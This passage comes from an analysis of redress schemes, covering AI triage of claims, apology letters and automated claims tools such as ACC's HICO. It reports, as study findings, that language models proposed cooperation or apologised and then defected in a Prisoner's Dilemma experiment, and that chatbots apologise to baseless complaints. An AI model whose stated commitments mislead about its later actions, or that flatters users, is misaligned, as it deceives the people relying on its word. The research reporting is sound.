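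Fewer claimants die before they are paid if an office handles dying claimants' cases first than if it buys software to work twice as fast but keeps taking claims at random. Under the priority rule, the other 900 claimants wait an average of one month longer. Combining the rule with the faster software gives the best result.

### Proving that you are dying

The office in the example knows who is seriously ill, but a real office has to find out, and it can be strict or lenient about the proof it requires.

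Suppose it demands a specialist's letter, and 30 of the 100 seriously ill people do not provide one. Some cannot get an appointment, and others would rather not ask a doctor how long they have left. Nobody outside the 100 qualifies. At 50 payments a month, about 37 people die unpaid instead of 28. Each of the 30 has a 42 per cent chance of dying before payment, compared with about 6 per cent for those who sent the letter.

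Now suppose the office asks people whether they are seriously ill and believes them. All 100 who are ill come forward, and so do 100 others who are mistaken about their health or dishonest. This doubles the priority group, which now takes four months to pay, but only about 32 people die unpaid. Missing an ill person does much more damage than including a healthy one, who delays others by only a fraction of a month.

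This supports a light test. The infected blood authority asks people at registration about circumstances that might give their claim priority, such as nearing the end of life (IBCA, 2025). But a light test can fail if too many people claim priority. If all 1,000 claimants said they were seriously ill, the order would be random again and 58 would die unpaid.

### Using AI to find urgent claims

Much of the ranking needs no AI. Software can work out from a date of birth that someone is 75, and claimants can report other relevant facts on a form. A language model might help when claimants do not mention an illness recorded in their medical file. It could search the file for signs of a condition such as advanced liver disease and suggest that an official contact the claimant.

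Such a tool would not have to be very accurate if the office used it only to add people to the priority group. Suppose a tool read every file at the strict office, with its 30 missing letters, and suggested 80 more people, of whom 20 were seriously ill. Three out of four suggestions would be wrong, but expected deaths before payment would still fall from 37 to about 33. If the office also let the tool remove people from the group, a mistake could send a dying person to the back of the queue, where a missed illness does the most harm.

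Predicting how long each claimant will live is harder than spotting a diagnosis, and the office would have less reason to trust the result. Old hospital records may be missing, particularly for people who were never registered with a support scheme. A model that treated a lack of records as a sign of good health would rank these people last. The office could check for this by running the tool on past claims and counting how many people it would have missed who died within a year, both overall and among those with few records.

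A model that scored each claim separately would also miss the links between claims. In the infected blood scheme, a sister's claim as an affected person depends on the claim of the brother whom the National Health Service infected. The authority has to assess his eligibility and the severity of his illness before it can pay her, though it does not have to pay him first. If she is dying, the authority needs to assess his claim now, even if he died years ago and his heirs are young and healthy.

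In July 2026 the authority's board discussed complaints that it was taking claims out of order. According to the draft minutes (IBCA, 2026), links between related claims can make the order look wrong from outside. The board agreed to explain the system better. The authority was also working on a database to link related claims, which it will need to deal with large numbers of affected people.

It has promised not to use AI to make decisions about people or their claims. A person's place in the queue ought to count as such a decision, even though it doesn't change their eligibility or award, because in the example it raises a seriously ill person's chance of dying unpaid from 6 per cent to 42 per cent. In July the board approved an ethics panel, whose advice may cover the use of AI. The panel will consider principles and policies, which would include the rules for a queue, rather than individual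 cases.

### Whether AI would shorten the wait

Michael Lye said AI was helping Australia's redress scheme make "faster decisions", a common argument for using it. How much time a tool can save depends on which step is slow. Suppose a claim spends ten months waiting for hospital records and two with an assessor. A tool that makes the assessor twice as fast cuts the total from twelve months to eleven. For a claimant with a 5 per cent risk of dying each month, the chance of dying before a decision falls from 46 per cent to 43. If the hospital took five months instead of ten and the assessor still took two, the chance would fall to 30 per cent.

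Payments by the infected blood authority suggest that evidence makes a large difference. These are the totals at 25 August 2026, from IBCA's *Registration and compensation progress update* (2026):

| Group | Started a claim | Received an offer | Received payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living infected people registered with a support scheme | 3,506 | 3,337 | 3,275 |
| Living infected people never compensated before | 991 | 82 | 73 |
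| Affected people | 384 | 106 | 95 |
| Estates of infected people | 904 | 80 | 69 |
| Total | 5,785 | 3,605 | 3,512 |

The payments came to about £2.26 billion. Ninety-three per cent of the people in the first group who started a claim had received payment, compared with 7 per cent of those never compensated before. Much of this gap exists because the authority did not invite most of the second group until the summer. But 145 people in that group had started a claim by early May, and nearly four months later the authority had paid only 73 people in the group, so at least 72 of the 145, about half, were still unpaid.

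The first group had records from the older support schemes. In March 2025, 244 of its claims were in progress, and by December more than 3,000 had been paid. Urch and Hobbs found that the authority still worked largely by hand during this period, so an office can evidently pay claims quickly without AI when the evidence already exists.

Board minutes for May (IBCA, 2026) show that just over 200 claims were awaiting resolution, most of them because the authority was waiting for information from one of the national health services. It has since set up specialist teams to deal with NHS trusts, which run the hospitals, and a working group with clinicians on how to word requests. AI could help hospitals find old records, or help the authority work out which hospital to ask. Using it to read the records faster once they arrive would save less time.

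No tool can solve the legal problem of a missing grant of probate. The authority offers up to £1,500 towards the legal costs and has published guidance.

Some of the longest delays came before there were any claims to process, so faster software would not have shortened them. A minister warned the Treasury in July 2020 that the government would have to pay substantial compensation and should start preparing. The inquiry made its full recommendations on compensation in April 2023, but the government chose to wait for the final report in May 2024.

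The Australian National Audit Office's *Department of Social Services’ Management of the National Redress Scheme* (2025) put the average time to process an application at 16.3 months. The Department of Social Services had set no targets for timely decisions. Sixty per cent of the 63,995 applications were still awaiting an outcome in July 2025. The average covers only completed applications, so it could rise as the department works through the older ones.

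Non-government institutions that take part in the scheme pay for redress to their own survivors, and the department took an average of 10.4 months to bring each one in. The auditors found that, among other things, the department needs to bring institutions in and process applications faster to finish before the scheme closes in June 2028. A tool that confirms where a claimant lived could speed up an assessment, but it cannot make an institution such as a church join the scheme.

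The size of the backlog is still a reason to try. The department completed about 21,000 applications in the scheme's first seven years, an average of 3,000 a year. To clear the roughly 38,000 waiting in mid-2025 within three years, it would have to complete nearly 13,000 a year, not counting new applications. Its recent pace may be well above the seven-year average, but even a modest amount of time saved on each file would matter.

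### How many mistakes speed is worth

Many claimants want faster payment even if the result is imperfect. Andrew Evans, whom the NHS infected with HIV and hepatitis C when he was five, chairs the campaign group Tainted Blood. He told the inquiry that speed had never been more urgent. He wanted the scheme to keep paying while the government continued correcting its rules, and to apply any improvements to people who had already claimed.

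By July 2026 the infected blood authority had decided to speed up processing, accepting that there might be imperfections and risks. It aimed to decide another 5,000 claims by the end of March 2027. A board member who supported the decision asked for regular reports on whether the balance between speed and risk was right.

The authority's Community Advisory Panel, whose members all have direct experience of the scandal, told the board in May that delay was causing growing anxiety and trauma. The panel thought the evidence requirements might be too cautious and suggested processing straightforward claims faster. In July, the board heard that officials had explored this kind of "triage" and rejected it because it risked creating bottlenecks.

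The panel's suggestion could shorten the average wait. If one assessor has a claim that takes ten weeks and five that take one week each, doing the long one first gives an average wait of 12.5 weeks. Doing it last cuts the average to five. But the person with the long claim then waits fifteen weeks instead of ten, and in this scheme that person may well be seriously ill and have few records. Sorting the claims also takes staff away from deciding them. A language model might do the sorting with little staff time, but the office would still need to put ill people first, however complicated their claims are.

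Decisions can be slow without being careful. Claimants to the Australian department waited 16 months on average for a decision. The department's 2021 quality framework called for staff to sample decisions and check that they were consistent, but the auditors found that nobody had done the sampling.

A fast process can be better for someone close to death even if it makes many mistakes. Suppose a careful office takes three months and is always right, while a fast one decides today but wrongly refuses some genuine claimants, who then need twelve months to overturn the refusal. A claimant with a 5 per cent monthly risk of death has a 14 per cent chance of dying during the careful process and a 46 per cent chance of dying during the appeal. The fast office leaves fewer such claimants unpaid as long as it wrongly refuses less than 31 per cent of them. If refused claimants give up instead of appealing,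 the limit drops to 14 per cent.

An office can avoid most of this trade-off by speeding up only approvals. It could quickly pay claims that clearly meet the rules and send the rest to an experienced assessor. An AI tool used this way would save time on easy claims but could not turn anyone down.

Another risk of fast approvals is that the authority may later ask for money back. Its chief executive told the board that legislation and Treasury guidelines require it to recover overpayments unless the person can show exceptional hardship. The advisory panel objected that reclaiming money people had accepted in good faith would undermine trust. If the state accepts errors for the sake of speed, claimants should not have to pay for them. The authority was still discussing with the government how to define hardship and make recovery more flexible.

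Partial payments reduce the problem. An advance of 75 per cent exceeds the final award only if the first estimate was more than a third too high. A careful official will seldom overestimate by that much, but GPT-5.4's largest errors on the Strasbourg awards were far bigger, so an office that based advances on a model's estimates would need someone to check each figure before paying. A fixed interim sum, like the £10,000 that Scotland's scheme pays to older applicants, needs no estimate. The assessor only has to decide that the claimant probably qualifies. The claimant can then use the money while still alive, and the assessor can work out the rest later.

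## Acknowledging the wrong

After the scheme has paid the woman from the children's home, she may still want someone to tell her that staff were wrong to beat her and that the church is responsible. Acknowledgment is a statement of this kind by those responsible. A payment doesn't always imply one, because an institution may pay only to avoid a lawsuit.

*Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) describes apology as a way to repair a relationship. By admitting and renouncing the wrong, the wrongdoer shows respect for the victim's dignity, which can ease resentment and make forgiveness possible. An apology can also correct the record for survivors whose files contain false stories about their childhood.

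Still, claimants can see a payment as acknowledgment and a delay as a lack of it. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Redress experiences*, applicants to the National Redress Scheme may take a long wait as a sign that the institution does not want to acknowledge the abuse. An advance payment of A$10,000 can feel like progress.

### The parts of an apology

The philosopher Nick Smith lists twelve features of the fullest kind of apology, as Magnus and colleagues explain. Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2024), in *AI Apology*, a review of research on apologies by machines, also list twelve components. For a redress letter, five parts matter most:

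- Naming the act, without apologising for a smaller wrong in place of the real one.
- Accepting responsibility, which only the responsible party can do.
- Recognising the effect on this person.
- Offering repair.
- Promising change, and then keeping the promise.

Smith treats his list as a benchmark, so an apology can lack some features and still be worth having. Harland and colleagues count following through as part of the apology. In their example, a waiter distracted by a phone spills coffee on a customer's book, and the apology includes replacing the book and putting the phone away.

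A fluent letter can easily miss one of the five parts. Suppose the church writes to the woman:

> We are deeply sorry that you suffered regular beatings at the home when you were nine. You told us that you still cannot sleep with the door closed, and that you left school early because you were afraid of your teachers. We enclose your payment and an offer of counselling. Inspectors now visit every home without notice and speak to the children alone.

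This letter names the beatings, describes their effect on her, offers repair and reports a change, but it never accepts responsibility. A neighbour who had heard about the beatings could express the same sorrow. One more sentence, such as "Our staff beat you, and we should have stopped them," would supply the missing admission. A language model could write that sentence, but only the church can decide whether to make the admission.

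### Apologies in Australia's scheme

Australia's National Redress Scheme offers survivors money, counselling and a "direct personal response" from each institution responsible. The scheme's *Direct personal response* describes this as a chance to receive an apology, which can include an account of what the institution has done to stop abuse happening to anyone else.

Survivors tick a box when they accept their offer and then receive the name, phone number and email address of a contact at the institution. They have to make the first contact. The Queensland Government's *What is a Direct Personal Response?* explains that the responsible department does not receive survivors' details. Survivors can choose a face-to-face meeting, a personal letter or another form of response. The department's representative is supposed to listen to them and learn from them.

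Far more survivors accept a direct personal response than complete one. The National Redress Scheme (2026) reported that 60.5 per cent of survivors accepted a direct personal response with their offer in July, but only nine survivors completed one that month. The scheme resolved 966 applications in July. If even half of those ended in an accepted offer, about 290 people accepted a direct personal response. An earlier update from the National Redress Scheme (2026) reported similar results for February, when 16 survivors contacted an institution to begin the process and six completed it. Survivors can get in touch at any time, so some of those who accepted in July may do so later.

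The scheme says that many survivors have found a direct personal response very important in helping them heal. This is the scheme's own account, and it can only describe people who went through with the process. Others may find it too hard to phone the organisation that ran the home. In the Parliament of Australia's *Evidence from the Department of Social Services*, the department acknowledged that many people do not take up the option and described a six-month trial of a new form called "soft outreach". The Australian Government's *Explanatory Statement* (2025) sets out later rule changes meant to improve data on these responses and avoid further harm to survivors. The Australian Government (2026) still calls counselling and direct personal responses central to the scheme's approach.

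Routine letters can also undermine acknowledgment long before an apology. Blue Knot, a support organisation, told the parliamentary committee that a survivor may read a letter asking for more information as a sign that the scheme does not believe them. Relationships Australia, which also supports applicants, said that survivors have to tell their stories several times, sometimes to people who respond like investigators.

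Public apologies can reach people who would never contact the institution. In July 2026, the National Redress Scheme (2026) announced apology events in Melbourne and four regional centres, alongside a parliamentary apology to survivors of child sexual abuse in Victoria's government schools. An institution that apologises this way can name the abuse and accept responsibility for it, but it cannot describe what the abuse did to one particular person.

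### Three tasks for a language model

A model could help an official write a better letter by comparing a draft with the five parts and with the claimant's file. It could then point out that the draft omits who beat her, or lists her stay in the home as eleven months instead of fourteen. The official can accept or reject each correction.

One risk is that every letter will sound the same. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) compared replies to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. Raters gave three language models average empathy scores between 4.14 and 4.20, against 3.71 for people with a background in psychology. But the models' replies also tended to follow a template. If two former residents of the same home compared their letters and found the same moving sentence about courage in both, neither would think the church had written it for them.

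A model could also help a claimant tell their story. Many applicants to the Australian scheme struggle with the question about their sexual abuse. SAMSN, a support service, said some clients wrote phrases such as "doing weird things", which were too vague to establish penetrative abuse. The scheme's payment table allows up to A$70,000 for penetrative abuse, compared with A$30,000 for contact abuse and A$5,000 for exposure. A model could explain why the detail matters, let the claimant answer at their own pace, and keep one clear account so they have to repeat it less often.

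But a model that suggests an answer could lead an honest person to give a false account, especially of events from fifty years ago. It could also tone down a true account. Blue Knot told the committee that some applicants may be advised to "dilute" accounts of extreme abuse to make them more believable, and a model might give the same advice. The model would be safer if it asked open questions, such as "What happened next?", and kept the claimant's own words alongside any edited version.

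The third task is to speak for the institution, by writing and sending the apology or by answering the survivor in conversation. It is unclear whether the result would be an apology at all, which is a more basic problem.

### Whether a machine can apologise for an institution

Magnus and colleagues argue that a chatbot can offer at most a rote apology, like a recorded message that apologises for keeping callers on hold. In their view, saying "I apologise" is an act that requires the right beliefs and social standing, and it commits the speaker to behave differently. Chatbots, they argue, lack beliefs and intentions, and cannot make the long-term plans that such a commitment requires. Chatbots also tend to apologise whenever a user complains, even when the complaint has no basis.

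They also consider whether people could treat a chatbot's apology as a useful fiction. Someone who asks a chatbot for a train time can treat the answer as a claim and check it, even if the chatbot doesn't assert anything. Pretending that the chatbot is sorry has no similar use, because the person learns nothing from it about the world beyond the chatbot.

Their examples are mostly chatbots apologising for their own mistakes. A model that apologises for beatings in a children's home has even less standing, since it had no part in them. It also gives up nothing by apologising. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Ohtsubo and Watanabe, who found that people perceive apologies as more sincere when the apologiser gives up more to make them.

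The best reply is that the church is apologising, not the model. Institutions always speak through someone, often a person who did nothing wrong. The bishop who signs the letter may be younger than the claimant, and a junior official may have drafted it. The church ran the home and pays the compensation. On this view, the model is only a writing tool, so it doesn't matter that it feels no remorse.

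This reply works for some parts of an apology. An institution can bind itself through an automatic process, as a shop does when its website accepts an order. If the church's leaders have decided to accept responsibility for every proven beating, a letter that nobody checked could still convey that decision and commit the church to a payment.

Recognising the effect on the woman is different, because someone at the church has to learn what happened to her. If a model reads her account, writes the letter and sends it, the letter may imply that someone at the church understands the effect on her when nobody there knows that she cannot sleep with the door closed.

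Three hundred letters that a bishop signs without reading have the same defect. The apology needs someone with authority to read her account, decide what the church admits and stand by the letter. A model can write the draft that this person adopts. If a model took the representative's place in a meeting, nobody from the church would have listened to her.

### How people react to the label

Experiments on supportive messages suggest how survivors might feel on learning that AI wrote their letter. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants described emotional situations and received AI-written replies, some of which the researchers attributed to humans. Participants rated those replies as more empathic and supportive, but gave lower ratings if they suspected that the supposed human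 had used AI. The label mattered most for replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring about them, both of which are important in an apology.

Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, found a weaker effect. Their participants rated advice to a friend facing a break-up, half of it written by GPT-4 and half by humans. In the first experiment, with 641 people, GPT-4's advice scored 4.02 out of 5 for quality, against 3.58 for the humans' advice, and the label made no significant difference. However, the researchers had excluded another 288 people who could not correctly recall their instructions, so the label may have been easy to miss.

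The second experiment, with 500 people, repeated the label on every page. This time, advice with an AI label scored 3.60 for quality, compared with 3.91 with a human label. The AI label also lowered the score for emotional empathy (how far the writer seemed to share the reader's feelings) from 3.41 to 3.08. Its effect on the quality score was about half the size of GPT-4's advantage over the human writers.

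People may also prefer a human reply that they consider worse. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let participants choose between a human and an AI, then gave them a reply from the source they chose. In the first three of the four studies, participants chose the human 57 to 62 per cent of the time but rated the AI replies higher. They rated the AI replies 0.83 points higher for empathy in the second study but only 0.18 points higher in the third, which used better human replies, some from trained crisis responders. This suggests that part of AI's advantage in such tests comes from weak human writing, although the third study also used different situations.

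A church that hid AI's role in an apology for abuse would be deceiving the survivor. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* compared replies by ChatGPT and physicians, and participants gave the highest empathy ratings to ChatGPT's replies when they thought a physician had written them. An office that cared only about ratings would therefore be tempted to hide the model's role. But Rubin and colleagues' results suggest that the apology could lose value for the survivor even if she only suspected that AI was involved.

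In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) studied apologies more directly, in two experiments with 399 people. In the first, participants imagined that a friend, John, had helped them organise a neighbourhood event that attracted harsh criticism. They read his apology, in some cases with a note saying that AI had helped write parts of it. They then rated, from 1 to 9, how likely a warm person and a cold person would each be to write like this.

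The researchers divided the "warm" rating by the sum of the "warm" and "cold" ratings. If someone gives an apology 8 for a warm person and 4 for a cold one, the score is 8 / (8 + 4), or 0.67. A score of 0.5 means the message is no evidence of the sender's warmth or coldness. The AI label made apologies a weaker sign of warmth, but it also made messages that blamed the participant a weaker sign of coldness. People seem to treat an AI-assisted message as less informative about its sender, not as proof that the sender doesn't care.

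If survivors react the same way, a church that discloses AI help would need to show its attitude in other ways, such as sending a named person to meet the woman or giving her evidence that it has changed how it runs its homes. But a badly received neighbourhood event is very different from childhood abuse. Rubin and colleagues' participants received replies about their own lives, but participants in the other experiments mostly judged messages to someone else or imagined themselves in a situation. Festor and colleagues note that people in acute need of empathy may respond differently.

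### Apologies between AI agents

Research on machine apologies began with service robots in the 2000s, according to Harland and colleagues. They found mixed results in the early work, where an apology could make people like a robot again without fully restoring their view of its intelligence. Most later research has also looked at how people respond to apologies, but Ufeoshi and colleagues examined what language models do after they apologise to each other.

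The experiment used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the standard version, each player receives 2 penalty points if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives none and the other player receives 10. Each player therefore does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

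Two copies of the same model played in each of 8,640 games. The researchers told them how the previous round had supposedly gone. Each copy decided whether to apologise in a message of up to 30 words, then saw the other's decision and message before choosing its next move.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always apologised after defecting and rarely after cooperating. Mistral Large 3 apologised even when it had cooperated and the other copy had defected. In 30 such games without information about earlier rounds, both copies apologised every time, and both then defected.

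Claude Opus 4.8's apologies predicted its next move better after it had defected against a cooperating partner. It then cooperated in the next round in about 73 per cent of games when it apologised and 41 per cent when it did not. After apologising in the same situation, GPT-5.5 cooperated in 96 per cent of games, Gemini in 99 per cent and Mistral in 48 per cent.

In 480 of the games, a model that apologised could also offer compensation by taking on some of the other copy's penalty points. The table shows what happened after a model defected against a cooperating partner. The last two columns cover only games in which the model offered compensation.

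| Model | Offered compensation | Average offer (points) | Cooperated next | Both cooperated next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 games | 4.4 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 games | 5.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 games | 3.7 | 36% | 21% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 games | 3.5 | 60% | 3% |

Mistral always paid but often defected again. When Claude apologised without paying, both copies cooperated in 9 of 16 games, compared with 3 of 14 when it paid. The samples are small and the models chose when to pay, so the results don't show that compensation caused any of the later behaviour. Paying also put the models at no lasting disadvantage, because each game ended after the next move.

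The experiment shows that a model's apology can predict its next action poorly, and that models differ greatly in this. In some messages, the model proposed cooperation just before it defected. An office that lets an AI assistant apologise to claimants for a lost document should therefore check whether the assistant stops losing documents. The church's promise of unannounced inspections has to come from people who can make sure they happen.

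### AI in restorative meetings

None of these experiments tested an AI system in a meeting between a victim and an offender, so they offer little guidance on restorative justice. The most modest uses of AI in such meetings would resemble the writing tasks. A model could help the woman work out what she wants to ask, or help the church's representative learn her file before they meet. A human facilitator could still run the meeting and notice when she needs to stop.

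Having a model play the offender would be much riskier. The staff member who beat her is probably dead, and a model could use old records to imitate him and express remorse. But he may never have felt any, and she could not tell which parts of the performance were true. She might find it useful to rehearse what she would have said to him, as long as she knew it was a rehearsal. The model's replies would not be an acknowledgment, because they would not come from him or the church that employed him.

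## What happened when claims offices used automated tools

The best-documented automated claims tools handle injury insurance and veterans' benefits, not redress for historical wrongs. New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), the state insurer that covers treatment and lost earnings after accidents, has released internal documents about a language model that flags payments to stop. In the United States, the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has audited several tools that help decide claims, including one that pays some claims with no human involved.

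We can infer little from these offices' error rates about how a tool would perform on redress claims. Someone with a sprained back usually has recent scans and doctors' letters, while the woman from the children's home may have one line in a register. Injury and veterans' payments also continue for months or years, which gives the office a reason to keep checking whether people still qualify, whereas most redress is a single payment.

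How an office chooses a tool's aim and how staff respond to its output do carry over to redress schemes. Administrators worried about fraud could easily build something like the New Zealand tool to find claims to refuse.

### New Zealand's search for payments to stop

In October 2025, ACC began a trial of a tool it called HICO, short for "Highly Influenceable Claims Outcomes". *ACC's 'fully operational' AI tool is finding claimants for staff to consider* (Bradley, 2026), published by the public broadcaster RNZ, describes the trial using documents released under New Zealand's Official Information Act. According to those documents, the model should "correctly identify claims that can be suspended quickly" by ACC's clinical advisers. ACC was under political pressure to slow the growth of long-term claims, and the Otago Daily Times' *ACC using AI to help decide who goes back to work* reports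 that ACC's minister had told it to reduce their number.

ACC described its use of AI more gently in public. In November 2025, deputy chief executive Michael Frampton told RNZ (2025) that AI was helping to identify people who might benefit from a further review, to make sure they were "receiving the right support".

HICO runs on Claude Sonnet 3.5, an Anthropic language model that newer ones have long surpassed. It reads medical notes, letters from health providers, scan results and transcripts of "recovery check-in" conversations between claimants and their case managers. The trial covered people with bruises, sprains or strains who had received weekly payments for 70 to 365 days, had been scanned in the past six months, and had current medical certification that they would remain unable to work.

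ACC's trial left out complex claims, severe injuries, and injuries from surgical mesh or childbirth. It also left out "sensitive claims", ACC's term for claims arising from sexual abuse or assault. The trial therefore gives no evidence about how the model would handle sensitive claims, which are the ACC claims most like those in redress schemes.

The model classified each claim as "suspend", "client on track" or "cannot assess". ACC tried three versions. The first flagged roughly 80 per cent of claims for possible suspension, and staff who checked them found that most were false positives. The second flagged far fewer. ACC settled on the third, which flagged about half and which it called more "balanced".

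Changing the instructions and selection criteria therefore changed the result greatly, but ACC blacked out the instructions when it released the documents. ACC said this was needed to prevent "improper gain or improper advantage", presumably because claimants might learn what to say. Western Australia gave a similar reason for hiding its redress criteria, but the argument is weaker for ACC because claimants do not write their own scan reports. The redaction also prevents outsiders from checking whether the instructions mention anything except reasons to stop paying.

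ACC's own analysis found that the tool behaved fairly across gender, age and ethnicity in the trial. ACC cautioned that some age bands had too few people to be certain and promised a fuller check later. Even a complete check of this kind would not establish that the tool was accurate, because a tool can flag every group at the same rate and be wrong about most people in each. ACC also listed risks including made-up output, unfair outcomes for Māori and staff relying too much on the tool.

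ACC put HICO into full use in June 2026. It still covers only minor injuries, but now applies to people after 50 days of payments instead of 70.

### What the 23.5 per cent means

When staff reviewed claims without HICO, clinical advisers recommended suspending about 15 per cent of them. With HICO, the figure rose to 23.5 per cent. Bradley reports this as a sign that the tool was much better than staff at finding claims to suspend, but it is unclear what the 23.5 per cent is a share of.

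The figure probably covers the claims the tool flagged and people then reviewed. In that case, advisers recommended suspending 235 of every 1,000 people flagged. Staff would still have reviewed fewer people unnecessarily with the tool, at 3.3 for each recommended suspension compared with 5.7 without it.

The percentage might instead be a share of all the claims the tool read. If the tool flagged 500 out of 1,000, the 235 recommended suspensions would be 47 per cent of those flagged. On either reading, the advisers recommended suspending payments for fewer than half of the people the tool flagged.

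Results since June are less detailed. Bradley gives the number of flagged claims as both 2,117 and 2,177. *ACC defends AI assessment tool amid surge in claim suspensions* (Walton, 2026) reports that Frampton later put the number at 2,100. He said half of the reviews led to no change, and in the other half ACC increased, modified or suspended the person's entitlements. He could not say how many of those changes were suspensions.

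How to judge the tool depends heavily on that missing number. If advisers recommended suspension as often as in the trial, and ACC followed them, about 490 of the 2,100 people would have lost their payments. About 560 others would have had an increase or some other change, which would support Frampton's claim that the reviews are a general check on whether people have the right support. But if nearly all the changes were suspensions, the tool would be leading to suspensions at about twice the trial's rate.

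Frampton also pointed out that 2,100 is small compared with the 105,000 new claims for weekly compensation in the past year, but most of those people were never candidates for the tool. If HICO still flags about half of the claims it reads, it has read only about 4,200, and a person whose file it reads has roughly an even chance of a review.

HICO can explain very little of the rise in letters ACC sends to suspend entitlements, although critics have linked the two. ACC sent 17,310 of these letters in 2021 and 68,147 between January and October 2026. In News Wire's *ACC suspension letters near 70,000 this year, four times the 2021 total* (2026), the lawyer Warren Forster, who represents claimants, describes the people who receive them as "effectively thrown on the scrapheap". The number of letters had already doubled between 2024 and 2025, before HICO went into full use, and all the claims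 it has flagged would account for only 3 per cent of the 2026 letters. Frampton said that ACC also sends the letter to people who reach pension age, and that it recently began sending it when a medical certificate expires.

These figures don't show whether the suspensions were right. Forster told RNZ that most clients he had represented after recent suspensions got the decision overturned with medical evidence, though this could take months. People who hire a lawyer probably have stronger cases than those who don't, so his clients' results are weak evidence of the overall error rate.

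ACC may not know the rate either. It does not routinely track whether people are working after they leave the scheme, according to News Wire's *ACC is using an AI tool to find injured New Zealanders* (2026). Of the 11,262 long-term claims that ended in the year to June 2026, 45 per cent had no recorded reason for ending. HICO mostly deals with newer claims, but ACC would still need to follow up with people after they leave the scheme to learn whether those flagged had recovered.

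In the United States, an audit by the Department of Veterans Affairs' Office of Inspector General (VA OIG, 2026) examined cases in which the department had moved to cut or stop a veteran's benefits, and found that staff had closed some of them prematurely. The American Legion Department of California, a veterans' organisation, reports errors in one third of the disability reduction cases. The audit examined the reduction process in general, not an AI tool. Its findings suggest that a person's decision to cut a payment is not a reliable test of whether a tool flagged the right case.

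### How an alert can steer the person who checks it

ACC's main defence is that people make all the decisions. Michael Dreyer, its deputy chief executive for technology, said that any recommendation to suspend is "an action taken by a case manager". According to the trial documents, however, the model labelled the claims it passed on "suspend". A case manager looked at each one and could then refer it to a clinical adviser.

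Staff who made a referral had instructions to ask the adviser "why you think incapacity is not related to the covered injury", which assumes the conclusion. A more open, pre-written question was whether the clinical information supported the view that the person's symptoms were due to the injury ACC covers.

Even the open version favours one side when the file contains little evidence. If a doctor's notes are too brief to show what is causing a man's back pain, they do not support a link to his accident. They also do not show that he has recovered from the accident, so he would have kept his payments if ACC had asked about recovery instead. The choice of question determines who loses when evidence is missing, much as a standard of proof does. Insurance Business' *ACC faces scrutiny over long-term exits and AI use* reports that, according to claimants' advocates, ACC ends many long-term claims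 on causation grounds.

Staff also had to treat each alert as high priority and review the claim within 72 hours. That is enough time to read a file but rarely enough to get a new scan or a specialist's opinion. Forster worries particularly about a sprain that hides a more serious, undiagnosed injury, which a reviewer who relies on the existing file will probably miss too.

The rise from 15 to 23.5 per cent could mean that the tool found more people who should lose their payments, or that the loaded question and the deadline led advisers to recommend suspending people who still qualified. Suppose the tool picked claims no better than staff had, so that 15 in every 100 suspensions would be correct. If advisers also recommended suspending one in ten of the other 85 people, the total would be 15 plus 8.5, or 23.5 per cent. The tool probably did help, given how much the three versions differed,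 but the published numbers aren't enough to tell how much.

ACC could find out by adding some claims that the tool had not flagged to the advisers' queue, with the same alert and wording. It could also give half the advisers a neutral question. It does not appear to have published such a test.

The closest measurement comes from an early VA project on high blood pressure. Software copied blood pressure readings and medications from a veteran's treatment records onto a summary sheet, and an employee then decided whether to raise the veteran's disability rating. Each sheet carried a note that the software did not check every source, so the employee still had to read all the evidence.

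VA OIG's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023) examined 60 of the project's 183 decisions and found that 16 of the 60 (27 per cent) were wrong. The auditors attributed the wrong decisions mainly to guidance that the project's managers had given employees, which differed from the department's usual manual on how to identify a veteran's typical blood pressure and when to order a medical examination. The sheets also had missing and inaccurate readings, and some gave no context, such as whether a nurse had taken a reading in an emergency room.

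The instructions that came with the tool seem to have done more harm than the tool's own mistakes. The audit was small, did not compare these decisions with ordinary ones, and did not cover deadlines. It does show that even when people decide every claim, they can all make the same mistake because they follow the same bad instruction.

The department's internal reviewers reported 100 per cent accuracy for summary sheets that the auditors found deficient. A contractor later found deficiencies on every sheet it examined. One of the project's leaders acknowledged that the internal reviewers, who were not experts in automation, may have been the wrong people for the job.

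Employees who overrule software can also be mistaken, so an office can't tell from the number of overrides how often its staff were right. The VA's rating software applies fixed rules to disability claims, and staff can override it. VA OIG's *Review of VBA's Process for System Overrides* (2026) examined about 26,600 overrides that concerned repeat medical examinations or counting the same symptoms twice. In about 5,200 of them, staff had no good reason to override or had misjudged the case. They failed to justify another 4,700 properly. The cost was small, at about $67,200.

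### People the search leaves out

None of HICO's three labels describes someone who receives too little. The closest is "client on track", which would group a woman who is missing a payment she is owed with people who have no problem. Forster made a similar point to RNZ, saying that technology could help find missed diagnoses or treatment, but "ACC is effectively selecting people to exit".

A tool that looks only for overpayments can bias a whole scheme even if every flag is correct. Suppose an insurer pays 1,000 people, of whom 100 receive $50 a week too much and 100 receive $50 a week too little. The errors cancel out, so the insurer pays the right total. It then uses such a tool to find and correct 60 of the overpayments, with no false flags. The number of wrong payments falls from 200 to 140, so the insurer can truthfully report better accuracy. But claimants as a group now receive $3,000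 a week less than they are owed.

A reviewer may notice that a flagged person needs more help, and Frampton said that some reviews had led to increases. But the model only flags people it classifies as those whose payments should stop, so it will not flag an underpaid person with an obviously serious injury.

ACC has a legitimate reason to look for claims that have gone on too long. It argued in its privacy assessment that staying on compensation longer than necessary leaves claimants "vulnerable to losing their pre-injury role". The problem is that ACC built a tool to find these claims and, as far as its documents show, none to find claims where compensation ended too soon.

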